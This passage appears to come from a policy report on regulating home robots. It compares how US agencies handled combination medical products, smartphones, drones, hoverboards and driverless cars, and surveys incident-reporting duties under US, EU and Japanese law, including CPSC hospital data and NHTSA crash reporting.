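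## How have regulators handled other products with many uses?

American regulators have already dealt with products that did not fit under one agency. FDA picks a lead office for products that combine a drug with a device, several agencies share responsibility for smartphones, and one agency took charge of drones. CPSC dealt with hoverboards after they began to catch fire, and the federal government and the states both regulate driverless cars. The drone rules are probably the best model for limiting the physical danger from home robots. Hoverboards may be a better guide to what will happen if robots reach homes before anyone has written a convincing safety test.

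### Drugs, devices and the "primary mode of action"

Some stents hold an artery open and also release a drug that stops it from narrowing again. The FDA has separate centres for drugs and devices, so in 1990 Congress told it to put one centre in charge of each combination product. The choice depends on the product's primary mode of action, the one that contributes most to its intended therapeutic effects.

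eCFR's *Designated agency component*, the federal regulation on these decisions, sets out how FDA makes the choice:

1. FDA identifies the product's primary mode of action. For the stent, this is holding the artery open, so the device centre leads.
2. If FDA can't identify it with reasonable certainty, it chooses the centre that already regulates combination products with similar safety and effectiveness questions.
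3. If there are no such products, it chooses the centre with the most expertise in the most significant of those questions.

A contact lens that corrects sight and also releases a glaucoma drug might need the last step, because its two purposes are independent. The drug would probably raise the harder questions, so the drug centre would lead.

FDA made these decisions for 15 years before it defined the test. In 2005 it explained in the Federal Register that close cases could depend on subtle distinctions, so that two slightly different products went to different centres. FDA checked the vast majority of its past decisions against the new definition and found that none would have changed. The definition therefore made the system easier to predict without changing much else. The lead centre can still consult the others or require separate applications. If FDA takes more than 60 days to decide,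 the product goes to the centre its maker recommended.

Strictly speaking, the example family's robot has no primary mode of action, because the test counts only therapeutic effects. If its maker added a skill for lifting patients, the test would count only the lifting, so FDA would lead even if the robot spent nearly all day on laundry.

Congress could write a broader test that compared all of a robot's purposes, but the lead agency would depend on how the test compared them. Suppose the robot did six hours of chores a day and ten minutes of lifting. CPSC would lead if the test were based on time spent. FDA might lead if it were based on which task the family needed most, or which was most likely to injure someone seriously. The maker could also change which agency leads by updating the robot, whereas a stent's purpose stays the same.

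FDA's question about expertise would suit a robot better, because it is based on the most serious danger rather than the most important benefit. For a robot like NEO, that danger is probably that it will fall over. But none of the agencies has much experience with walking machines, so even this question might not have a clear answer.

A bigger obstacle is that FDA's centres all belong to one agency, while no office has a similar power to assign a robot to CPSC, OSHA or the FTC. The lead agency also couldn't use the others' powers. If CPSC led, it still couldn't require the maker to get permission before selling the robot. Copying the 60-day rule would also be unwise, since most makers would presumably recommend the agency that asked the least of them.

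### Smartphones: several agencies and no lead

A smartphone can be a camera, a bank card and a heart monitor. In 2013, after medical apps had become common, FDA published a policy that focused on riskier medical functions, such as controlling an insulin pump, and did not regulate general-purpose phones. A phone's maker does not become a medical device manufacturer just because someone else's medical app runs on the phone, but it does if the company markets the phone itself for a medical purpose.

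Other agencies handle the phone's other hazards. The FCC authorises its radio and limits how much radio energy the user's body may absorb. CPSC deals with dangerous batteries. In September 2016 it announced a recall of about 1 million Samsung Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States, and expanded it to about 1.9 million the next month after some replacements also overheated. The Department of Transportation banned the Note 7 from aircraft. Samsung later released an update that stopped the remaining phones from charging.

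This division has worked fairly well for medical functions. In 2024 the FDA authorised software that turns some of Apple's AirPods into hearing aids for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. Apple then delivered the software as an update to earbuds that people already owned, which is much like adding a skill to a robot after sale.

Some of the same division of responsibility would work for home robots. The FCC already authorises their radios, and CPSC could treat a robot battery that catches fire much as it treated Samsung's phone batteries. FDA could review a robot's medical functions without reviewing its household ones.

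But FDA could leave the phone alone because the phone itself was fairly harmless. A robot's general-purpose platform is its most dangerous part, since any skill that moves the robot's legs might make it fall on a child. The phone approach also deals poorly with harm that comes from how people use the whole product. State bans on texting while driving, for example, mostly apply to drivers rather than to the phone's design.

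### Drones: one agency for the whole machine

A drone can film a wedding, inspect a roof or carry a parcel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates its safety in all three cases, because federal law defines an aircraft by its ability to fly, not its purpose. Raphael Pirker, who had flown a foam model plane to film a university campus, challenged the agency's authority to fine him. In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board ruled that unmanned planes like his were aircraft too.

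The FAA's rules for commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) generally forbid flying over people not involved in the flight, unless those people are sheltered. The eCFR's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* lists four categories of drones exempt from this ban. *Task E. Operations Over People*, a study guide from Middle Tennessee State University, gives the weight limit for the lightest category.

| Category | What the drone must satisfy | Where it may fly over people |
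|---|---|---|
| 1 | It weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and has no exposed blades that would cut skin | Generally anywhere, but it may stay over a crowd only if it broadcasts its identity |
| 2 | It would injure someone less severely than a rigid object that transferred 11 foot-pounds (15 joules), and has no such blades or safety defects | As for category 1 |
| 3 | The same, but with a limit of 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) | Never over a crowd, and otherwise only in passing or at a restricted site where people know about it |
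| 4 | It has an FAA airworthiness certificate | Wherever its operating limits allow, with the same condition for crowds |

A 1 kg bag of sugar lands with about 15 joules of energy after falling 1.5 metres, and about 34 joules after falling 3.5 metres. The rules compare the severity of the injuries, so a soft or collapsible drone may carry more energy than the limit if less of it reaches the person.

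Makers do most of the checking for drones in categories 2 and 3. They test or analyse the drone by a method the FAA has accepted, then declare which serial numbers comply. The FAA can inspect the factory and watch the tests. It can also rescind the declaration, and in an emergency it can do so immediately. The listed drones are then barred at least from flying over people. Makers must have a way to notify the FAA and the public about defects.

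The rules took effect in April 2021, but no drone appears to have qualified for category 3 until AgEagle's eBee X did in October 2022. Flying over bystanders remained illegal without a waiver, so the delay did not expose them to untested drones.

Ingold recommends the FAA's approach as a template for home robots. NEO's published weight and speed give a rough idea of what similar limits might mean:

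| What NEO is doing | Energy | Compared with the drone limits |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at normal speed with empty hands | About 30 joules | Above the limit for category 2, below that for category 3 |
| Walking at the same speed with a 25 kg load | About 54 joules | Above both |
| Falling from a standing position | About 250 joules | About seven times the higher limit |

Despite these figures, NEO might pass such a test, because it has padding and a falling robot might transfer only part of its energy to the person it hits. But a 30 kg robot can also pin a toddler underneath it, whereas a drone normally bounces off or drops to the ground. A test for robots would therefore need to limit crushing as well as impact, and to include whatever the robot was carrying.

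The FAA also lets one drone qualify for several categories, as long as the pilot can't switch between modes by accident. A home robot could have similar modes, walking slowly and carrying only light objects when a child is in the room, and moving furniture only when nobody is nearby. A drone's pilot chooses the mode, but a busy family would often forget to, so the robot would have to switch by itself and its maker would have to prove that it did so reliably.

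Ingold's own proposal departs from the drone rules. He would put home robots with autonomous arms in a high-risk tier, and humanoids used to care for children, older people or patients in a higher one. In the example household, the same robot would move between tiers depending on whether it was folding laundry or helping the older woman. That would revive the dispute over intended use that physical limits could avoid. His high-risk tier would also cover both a 3 kg wheeled robot with a small gripper and a 30 kg humanoid.

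The FAA's approach has limits even for physical harm, because impact energy doesn't measure the risk from boiling water or the wrong pill. The agency can also hold a certified pilot responsible for each flight, but a robot that runs on its own model has no pilot. For robots run by remote operators, regulators could easily copy the FAA's rule that a pilot may not fly more than one drone at a time.

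The FAA took responsibility for the whole drone, but it declined to regulate privacy when it wrote its main drone rules in 2016. Similarly, even if one agency were responsible for the safety of every home robot, the guest whom a remote operator recorded in event 4 would still have to rely on the FTC or a state law.

### Hoverboards: a voluntary standard after the fires

A hoverboard is a small platform with a wheel at each end, which the rider steers by leaning. It is part toy and part vehicle, but its most urgent danger came from its lithium-ion battery. A damaged or badly made cell can heat itself until it ignites, and the heat can then set off the cells beside it.

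Hoverboards became popular in 2015, before there was a standard for their electrical systems. On 18 February 2016, Howell (2016), then CPSC's acting head of compliance, wrote to makers, importers and retailers. CPSC had received reports of 52 fires in 24 states since the start of December, with more than $2 million in damage. His letter said that staff considered boards defective if they did not meet UL 2272, a new voluntary standard. CPSC might stop such boards at the border or seek a recall.

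CPSC used its weak powers cleverly. It didn't have to write a rule or analyse its costs and benefits, and it gave laboratories a way to answer the open question of what counts as a defect. It also acted quickly, when UL had issued only an outline of the standard. The full version followed in November.

On 6 July 2016, ten firms recalled about 501,000 hoverboards after at least 99 incidents, according to CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). More than half of the boards came from one company, Swagway. The recall came seven months after CPSC began counting fires and 13 months after the first of these boards went on sale. Shops had kept selling some of them until May, three months after Howell's letter. At CPSC's request, the online marketplace operator Alibaba began requiring safety certificates for hoverboards from outside sellers.

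Boards that did not meet the standard remained in people's homes. In March 2017 two children died in a house fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which local fire officials blamed on a charging hoverboard. The board did not comply with UL 2272. By February 2018 CPSC had counted 283 fires and overheating incidents, and Kaye (2018), by then the head of compliance, wrote that they "overwhelmingly" involved boards that failed to meet the standard. This suggests that UL 2272 helped, although Kaye did not say how many compliant boards were in use. He was also more cautious than Howell, writing that staff "may determine" that a non-compliant board was a substantial hazard, which left a company more room to argue.

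CPSC later used the same approach for e-bikes and e-scooters, in a letter to more than 2,000 manufacturers and importers. It has had much more trouble making the standards mandatory. On 30 April 2025 the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to propose a rule, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) reported. The opponents wanted to wait for a bill in Congress and for a White House review. Two weeks later, after President Trump had dismissed the three commissioners who had voted for the rule, the remaining two voted to withdraw the proposal before publication, according to CPSC's *Record of Commission Action* (2025).

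CPSC proposed a rule again in June 2026. Acting Chairman Peter Feldman supported it, though he is wary of new rules, and called the hazards "well-documented" in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman* (2026). CPSC's *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (2026) linked batteries in e-bikes, scooters, hoverboards and similar products to 39 deaths and 181 injuries between 2019 and 2023. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final rule since the proposal, although the first hoverboard fires were more than ten years ago.

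The proposal also casts doubt on whether meeting a voluntary standard makes a product safe. CPSC found that even the 2024 edition of UL 2272 did not adequately reduce the risk, partly because it had no test for connecting an incompatible charger. It also found that the products as a whole did not substantially comply with the relevant standards. A standard produced quickly was still much better than none, but it needed regular checking.

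CPSC could use this approach for a home robot's battery immediately. In the same proposal, CPSC confirmed that its authority includes products that consumers use but a company owns, such as rental scooters. This should help it regulate rented robots too.

Doing the same for falls would be harder. Battery fires had a familiar cause, and engineers knew how to test for it. There is no comparable standard for a two-legged robot in a house, so anyone writing a letter like Howell's would have nothing convincing to cite. If several robots injured children next year, CPSC would first have to wait for someone to write the test. The recall itself might be quicker, because the maker could restrict every robot through software.

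### Driverless cars: Washington and the states

American law used to divide responsibility for cars clearly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulated the vehicle, while each state licensed drivers and set the rules of the road. In a driverless car, the software is part of the vehicle and also does the driving. If it ignores a police officer's signal, the failure can be treated as both a vehicle defect under NHTSA's authority and bad driving under the state's.

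Carmakers can sell vehicles without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but they must certify that the vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect, and companies with driverless cars must report certain crashes to it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has more control, because companies need its permit to test driverless cars or offer them to the public. A paper from the California State Assembly notes that Cruise, once a leading robotaxi company, lost its permits for deployment and for testing without a driver.

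California also divides its share of the work between two agencies. The California Public Utilities Commission decides when a company may charge passengers, and on 14 August it approved a filing by the robotaxi company Waymo under its rules (CPUC, 2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules in April that expand its powers (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Emergency officials can now tell a company to move its cars out of an area or keep them away within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

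State and federal authorities both acted after Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with roadworks. On 18 May 2026 the cars drove into active construction zones, and restrictions and corrective measures followed in California. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had driven past signs closing freeway ramps (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

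These measures evidently did not solve the problem. In November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways starting 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the company's reply that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

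California's DMV was able to ban Waymo from freeways by changing its permit, but only in that state. Waymo then chose to pause freeway trips everywhere else it offered them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), which meant Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo then announced two federal recalls on Friday 20 November, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for mistakes when police direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The company filed both with NHTSA (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and one recall still had no fix at the end of the month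 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

The two systems overlapped, but each did something the other could not. The recalls covered cars in every state and required Waymo to find a remedy. California could remove the danger before a remedy existed, without waiting for an injury. It could also ban only freeway driving and let the cars keep driving on city streets, where the problem was less pressing.

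CPSC does not issue a similar permit for home robots that it could change. After event 5, in which a pan of hot water slips from the robot's hand, a regulator with the DMV's powers could forbid the maker's robots to carry hot liquids until the maker showed that the grip was reliable, while still letting them fold laundry. CPSC could negotiate the same limit, but if the maker refused, the agency would have to prove a defect.

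States control driverless cars partly because everyone shares the roads. They would have a weaker case for requiring a permit to use a robot in a private kitchen. They could more easily license the company that supplies remote operators, since they already license many businesses that work in people's homes. Federal product safety law generally stops states from setting different requirements for a risk that a CPSC standard already covers. No such standard exists for home robots, so states have some freedom to act, though a maker might then face 50 sets of rules.

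Even a good copy of the regulatory system for cars would miss many of the risks from home robots. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that rules for autonomous vehicles and industrial robots do not address the full range of risks from embodied AI, which include surveillance and unhealthy attachment to machines. They recommend mandatory testing and certification. Home robots would be harder than cars to test against a common standard, because all drivers must follow traffic laws but families have very different ideas about how someone should behave in their kitchen.

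### Why some products got a lead regulator

The FAA could lead on drones because its authority already covered anything that flew, whatever the customer used it for. The FDA could choose a lead centre for the drug-releasing stent because Congress had told it to and both centres belonged to the same agency. But no American law gives one agency authority over machines that move around a house by themselves, and no office can choose a lead from among the existing agencies.

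Smartphones had less need for a lead regulator, because an engineer can test a phone's battery without knowing which medical apps it runs. Driverless cars did need coordination, but the federal and state governments both had long-standing powers and good reasons to keep them. A single lead regulator would have required Congress either to take control of driving away from the states or to let each state set its own vehicle standards.

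CPSC led on hoverboards mostly by default, because they were consumer products, the main danger was fire, and no other agency had a stronger claim to jurisdiction. Event 1, in which the robot falls on the child, is similar because CPSC already has jurisdiction over the robot and the harm is physical. Drones are treated differently. A drone must meet the FAA's conditions before it may fly over strangers, whereas shops could sell hoverboards until CPSC had enough evidence to stop them. Shops can currently sell home robots on the same terms as hoverboards.

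## Which robot incidents must be reported today, to whom and how fast?

If shops can sell home robots until CPSC has evidence against them, it matters how the agency gets that evidence. No American, EU or Japanese law appears to require a report simply because a home robot was involved in an accident. Makers, employers and businesses that hold data have separate reporting duties, most of which apply only when someone is badly hurt or data leaks. The family may know the most about an incident, but it does not have to report anything.

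| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | Information that reasonably supports a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | CPSC | Usually not, unless a recall or legal action follows |
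| US medical device reporting rules | Mainly makers | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Yes, in edited form |
| US workplace injury rules | Employers | An employee's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | OSHA | Partly |
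| US state breach laws | Businesses that hold the data | Unauthorised access to listed kinds of personal data | Varies, 30 days in California | The people affected, and often the attorney general | In some states |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation, Article 20 | Makers | A death or serious harm to health caused by a product | Without undue delay | The authority where the accident happened | No |
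| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, then a final report | A national cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Not usually, but makers must tell affected users |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet in effect for robots) | Makers of high-risk AI | A death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread breach | The market surveillance authority | No |
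| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours | The data protection authority | No, but people at high risk must be told |
| Japan's Consumer Product Safety Act | Makers and importers | A death, an injury needing 30 days' treatment, lasting disability, carbon monoxide poisoning or fire | 10 days | The Consumer Affairs Agency | Usually, sometimes without names |

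FDA's reporting rules cover malfunctions that hurt nobody, but only if the robot is a medical device. Some care agencies would then have to report too. The rules treat agencies that provide therapy at home much like hospitals, giving them 10 working days to report a death or serious injury. An agency that only helps with washing and dressing probably falls outside those rules.

Article 20 of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies only after an accident. A maker that concludes its product is dangerous must generally alert the authorities even if nobody has been hurt, but it makes that judgement itself.

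The AI Act's incident-reporting duty, Article 73, may never apply directly to most robots. It covers only high-risk AI, and for AI that is high-risk under product law it starts only on 2 August 2028. Since the 2026 amendments it no longer applies directly to machinery, so a similar duty would cover a robot that counts as machinery only if the Commission added one to machinery law. A robot that counts as a household appliance would probably not be covered by any such duty.

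### How the CPSC duty works

A company that receives a worrying complaint about its robot should go through four steps:

1. It passes the information to the person responsible for reporting. CPSC's regulations normally allow five working days for this.
2. It decides whether the information is reportable. The test, in LegalFix's *Information which should be reported; evaluating substantial product hazard*, a copy of the regulation, is whether someone "could reasonably conclude" that a reportable defect or risk exists. The first report of a potential hazard can be enough.
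3. If it is truly unsure, it investigates, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, CPSC presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found.
4. It reports within 24 hours of having reportable information.

The relevant information includes complaints, legal claims, test results, production data and safety-related design changes. CPSC tells companies that a report can be required even if nobody has been injured, and its staff advise "when in doubt, report". A report isn't an admission of fault, and many reports lead to no corrective action.

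The duty has two main triggers for a home robot. One is a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. The other is an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, with or without a defect. A maker that argues occasional falls are normal for any two-legged machine, and so not a defect, might escape the first trigger but not the second. CPSC presumes that fractures, concussions and injuries that keep someone off work for more than a day are serious.

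The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2019) also requires a report when a product fails a voluntary standard on which CPSC has formally relied. This requirement does not currently affect home robots because CPSC has not formally relied on any robot standard.

Some software defects should be easier to recognise as reportable than hardware defects. A badly made joint may affect only one batch of robots, but a maker normally sends the same software to all its robots. If an update weakens one robot's grip, the maker has good reason to suspect that the others have the same problem.

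It is less clear when a robot maker "receives" information. A toaster company usually learns about a fire from a customer, whereas a robot might automatically send its maker a record of every fall. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) treats a firm as knowing what it would have learned by exercising due care. A maker would therefore have a poor excuse for not reporting if it had collected thousands of fall records and never looked at them, and a better one if it had collected no records and no customers had complained.

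### The treadmills that changed speed by themselves

The latest large penalty for failing to report concerned another machine that moved unexpectedly. Between March 2018 and October 2022, Johnson Health Tech Trading received at least 874 reports of Horizon treadmills speeding up, stopping or changing speed, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). At least 71 of the reports mentioned injuries. The company changed production twice in 2021 to reduce the danger, but incidents continued, and CPSC alleged that the company still did not report immediately. It recalled the treadmills in October 2022.

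More than 90% of those reports apparently involved no injury, so the case shows that many near misses can be enough to require a report. It also suggests that a robot maker should not quietly fix a dangerous grip with another update and assume the matter is closed. The fix would be evidence that the maker knew about the problem.

The $16.875 million penalty, announced on 4 August 2026, is close to the maximum. Under the limits set in 2022, CPSC can seek up to $120,000 for each violation and up to $17.15 million for a related series. Each product can count as a separate violation, so a maker could reach the $17.15 million limit with 143 robots. The exercise company Peloton paid more, $19.065 million, because it had both failed to report incidents and sold recalled treadmills (CPSC, 2023). Executives can also go to prison for knowingly and wilfully failing to report.

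It is less certain that these penalties change behaviour. Companies in the same group had already paid $500,000 over treadmills (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Co and Horizon Fitness Inc to Pay $500,000 Penalty*) and $3 million over other fitness machines (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty*, 2015). This time, the firm must also appoint a product safety official, carry out annual audits and send CPSC sworn compliance reports for three years (Feldman, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026). CPSC accepted the settlement provisionally, subject to public comment.

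Other owners may not find out about an incident even when the company reports it on time. CPSC generally cannot disclose the report unless it files a complaint, reaches a settlement over a remedy, makes a public health finding or gets the company's consent. A family can publish its own account through SaferProducts.gov, CPSC's public database, after the maker has had a chance to comment. The database accepts reports of a risk of injury, so it could include the slipping pan, but only if the family knew about the website and submitted a report.

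### Could CPSC find a home robot in hospital records?

CPSC receives reports from companies, and since 1972 it has also collected records from a sample of hospital emergency departments through the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). Trained coders read the records, pick out injuries connected with consumer products, and enter a product code and a short description. CPSC uses the sample to estimate injuries nationwide.

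Sampling hospitals works well for common products such as ladders but poorly for a rare new machine. CPSC (2026) reported that roughly 70 of more than 5,000 hospitals participate, with none in 14 states. According to CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020), one case in the sample represents up to 50 nationally. If each robot injury treated in an emergency department had a one in 50 chance of entering the sample, about 35 would have to occur before CPSC had an even chance of seeing one.

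CPSC might still not recognise a robot injury, because the 2020 manual tells coders to ignore industrial robots, class toy robots with dolls, and put "all other robots" under computers and electronic games. If a falling humanoid broke a child's arm, the injury would therefore get the same product code as one caused by a dropped laptop. CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023) lists no new robot code in its summary of changes up to January 2023. Hoverboards got a code, shared with powered skateboards, only in January 2020, about four years after the fires began.

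An analyst has a better chance of finding robot incidents by searching the description for "robot" or "NEO", since coders have up to 400 characters and should include brand names. But a doctor treating a broken arm has little reason to ask which software version the robot was running or whether someone was operating it remotely. CPSC could ask the family, but it follows up on fewer than 1% of cases.

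Two of the example household's injuries might not enter the system. The manual excludes most injuries at work, so the carer's back injury would be left out. It also excludes injuries associated only with medicines in people aged five or older, so a coder would leave out the older woman if her record mentioned the wrong pill but not the robot. A broader programme with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to collect more kinds of injury at some hospitals. Carrier Management (2025) reported in April that, after staff cuts at the centres, CPSC would stop collecting data on adverse drug effects and car accidents.

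CPSC plans to replace the system with NEISS-R by early 2027. A contractor, KONZA Health, will filter electronic records from 100 hospitals across all 50 states, and CPSC will use AI to look for patterns. In *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System*, Foley & Lardner expects the number of records to rise from about 400,000 a year to roughly 2 million. That should make injuries from rare products easier to detect, especially if the software can search doctors' notes for mentions of robots instead of relying on the old codes. CPSC does not appear to have explained how it will classify robots.

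The expansion also depends on hospitals agreeing to take part. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) describes a presentation that told hospitals they were "required" to join, though Feldman later said participation was voluntary. The American Hospital Association and privacy experts objected to how much patient data KONZA would receive. Feldman replied that the contractor would keep contact details separately for up to six months, for the rare cases that CPSC wanted to investigate. Those details could be especially useful in robot incidents, because the family may be the only people who can describe what the machine was doing.

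### The six events

The following table assumes that the robot is not a medical device and that its maker learns what happened.

| Event | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Child's broken arm | Probably a report to CPSC | A report under Article 20 | A report if treatment takes 30 days |
| 2. Carer's injured back | Possibly CPSC, and OSHA if she is admitted to hospital | A report under Article 20 if the injury is serious | Unclear, because the duty concerns harm to consumers |
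| 3. Wrong pill | Probably none after one mistake | None unless she becomes seriously ill | None unless she becomes seriously ill |
| 4. Guest recorded | Probably none | A data protection report if the operator broke the maker's rules | None under the product accident law |
| 5. Slipping pan | A report to CPSC if the evidence points to a dangerous fault | None under Article 20 | None |
| 6. Intruder | Possibly a state breach notice, and possibly CPSC | A cybersecurity report, and usually a data protection report | None under the product accident law |

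The carer's back injury could easily go unreported. OSHA requires a report only if she is formally admitted to hospital for treatment within 24 hours of the injury, which is unusual for a strained back. If an American family had hired her directly, OSHA would get no report. Her agency might have to enter the injury in its own log, but it has no duty to tell the robot's maker or CPSC. In Munich, the agency would have to notify its accident insurer if the injury kept her off work for more than three days.

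Under the GDPR, a breach means a failure of security, so the duty to report the guest's case depends on whether the operator was disobeying instructions. If the operator secretly kept a copy of the recording, the maker would normally have 72 hours to tell the authority, and it might also have to tell the guest, whose name it may not know. If the maker routinely recorded everyone who walked past, that could be a much larger violation of the law, but the maker would not have to report it as a breach. In the United States, state breach laws typically cover data such as bank details and social security numbers, and rarely cover ordinary video of a living room.

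An intrusion into the robot is the incident most likely to require several reports. In Europe, the maker would have to warn the cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that someone was exploiting a flaw in the robot. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to robots sold earlier. If the intruder reached video held by the maker, the data protection authority would need a report too. But if the intruder guessed the family's password, there might be no flaw to report, and the maker would have to decide whether the intrusion was a severe security incident.

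The pan and the pill are the hardest cases because a dangerous mistake may not injure anyone. CPSC's duty is the most useful for the pan. If the maker's tests show that the update weakened the grip, the maker must report it, because boiling water could cause severe burns. If the maker finds only a worn tendon in one old robot, it may reasonably decide there is nothing to report, although a tendon that wears out too early could also be a defect. Japan's duty and Article 20 would not apply in either case.

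Whether the maker must report the pill mistake depends more on the robot's legal category than on the danger. If the robot were a medical device in the United States, choosing the wrong medicine would probably be a reportable malfunction even if the woman felt fine, because the same mistake could seriously harm her next time. If it were a household product, it would only have picked up the wrong object once. The maker would have a much stronger reason to report if it knew that the camera often confused pill bottles, but most families would probably notice the mistake, put the right bottle within reach and never complain to the maker.

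No recipient would see all six events. CPSC could in theory hear about every one except the guest's recording, but only if the maker knew about them and judged them serious enough to report. Splitting the reports this way could hide a common cause. For example, if one update made the robot turn too quickly and weakened its grip, the care agency might log the back injury and the maker might receive a complaint about the pan, but neither would have to tell the other.

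## What would incident reporting for home robots need?

A reporting system for home robots would have to connect events such as the carer's injured back and the slipping pan, which can be recorded separately under today's rules. Two US systems are worth borrowing from. One requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and the other lets pilots report near misses in confidence.

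### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Since 2021, NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

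| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within 5 days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

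NHTSA requires a crash report only if the driving software was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. The agency includes those 30 seconds because control may pass between the software and a person shortly before impact.

The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice", which NHTSA defined broadly. A complaint, a news story or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, eight times the most CPSC can seek.

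The 2025 amendment loosened the order's requirements. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline for reporting some crashes, and companies no longer have to file monthly reports when they have nothing to report. They also no longer have to report some minor collisions, mainly those in which another driver bumped the automated car. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, objected that the new version left out useful reports and did little about companies that under-report.

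NHTSA didn't need a new act of Congress to order incident reporting, because it already had a general power to demand reports. The Consumer Product Safety Act gives CPSC a similar power for specific regulatory or enforcement purposes, so CPSC may be able to issue a comparable order for home robots under existing law.

### What the crash reports revealed

The reports showed that remote operators can cause crashes, a danger that home robots share. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote employee was driving. In July 2025 an employee took over a car, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 a remotely driven car hit a barricade at a construction site. Both crashes became public only when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions.

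Another case followed in Houston in May, when a remote operator trying to free a stuck car drove it into a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), this was the first time Tesla had used the form's own field to mark the driver as remote. Analysts can count entries in a field much more easily than remarks in a description.

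Electrek also observed that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision, but successful interventions do not produce crash reports. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so the three crashes might have come from a hundred interventions or a hundred thousand.

The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage either. Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Tesla says an average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles. But the robotaxi mileage was partly a guess, the two figures may not count the same kinds of collision, and Electrek found that other drivers had caused most of Tesla's crashes.

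In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the reports are an early warning of defects and were never meant for comparing companies. That is reasonable for an investigator who can demand the mileage later, but everyone else can only guess how the companies compare.

Crash counts also depend on how well each company can detect crashes, so a company that detects more of them can look more dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars automatically send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

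Automatic detection can fail too. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla had filed some reports months late and had blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in October 2025, lists more than 100 possibly late reports. NHTSA asked for a history of system outages and asked whether faulty communication modules in the cars had delayed notice of some crashes.

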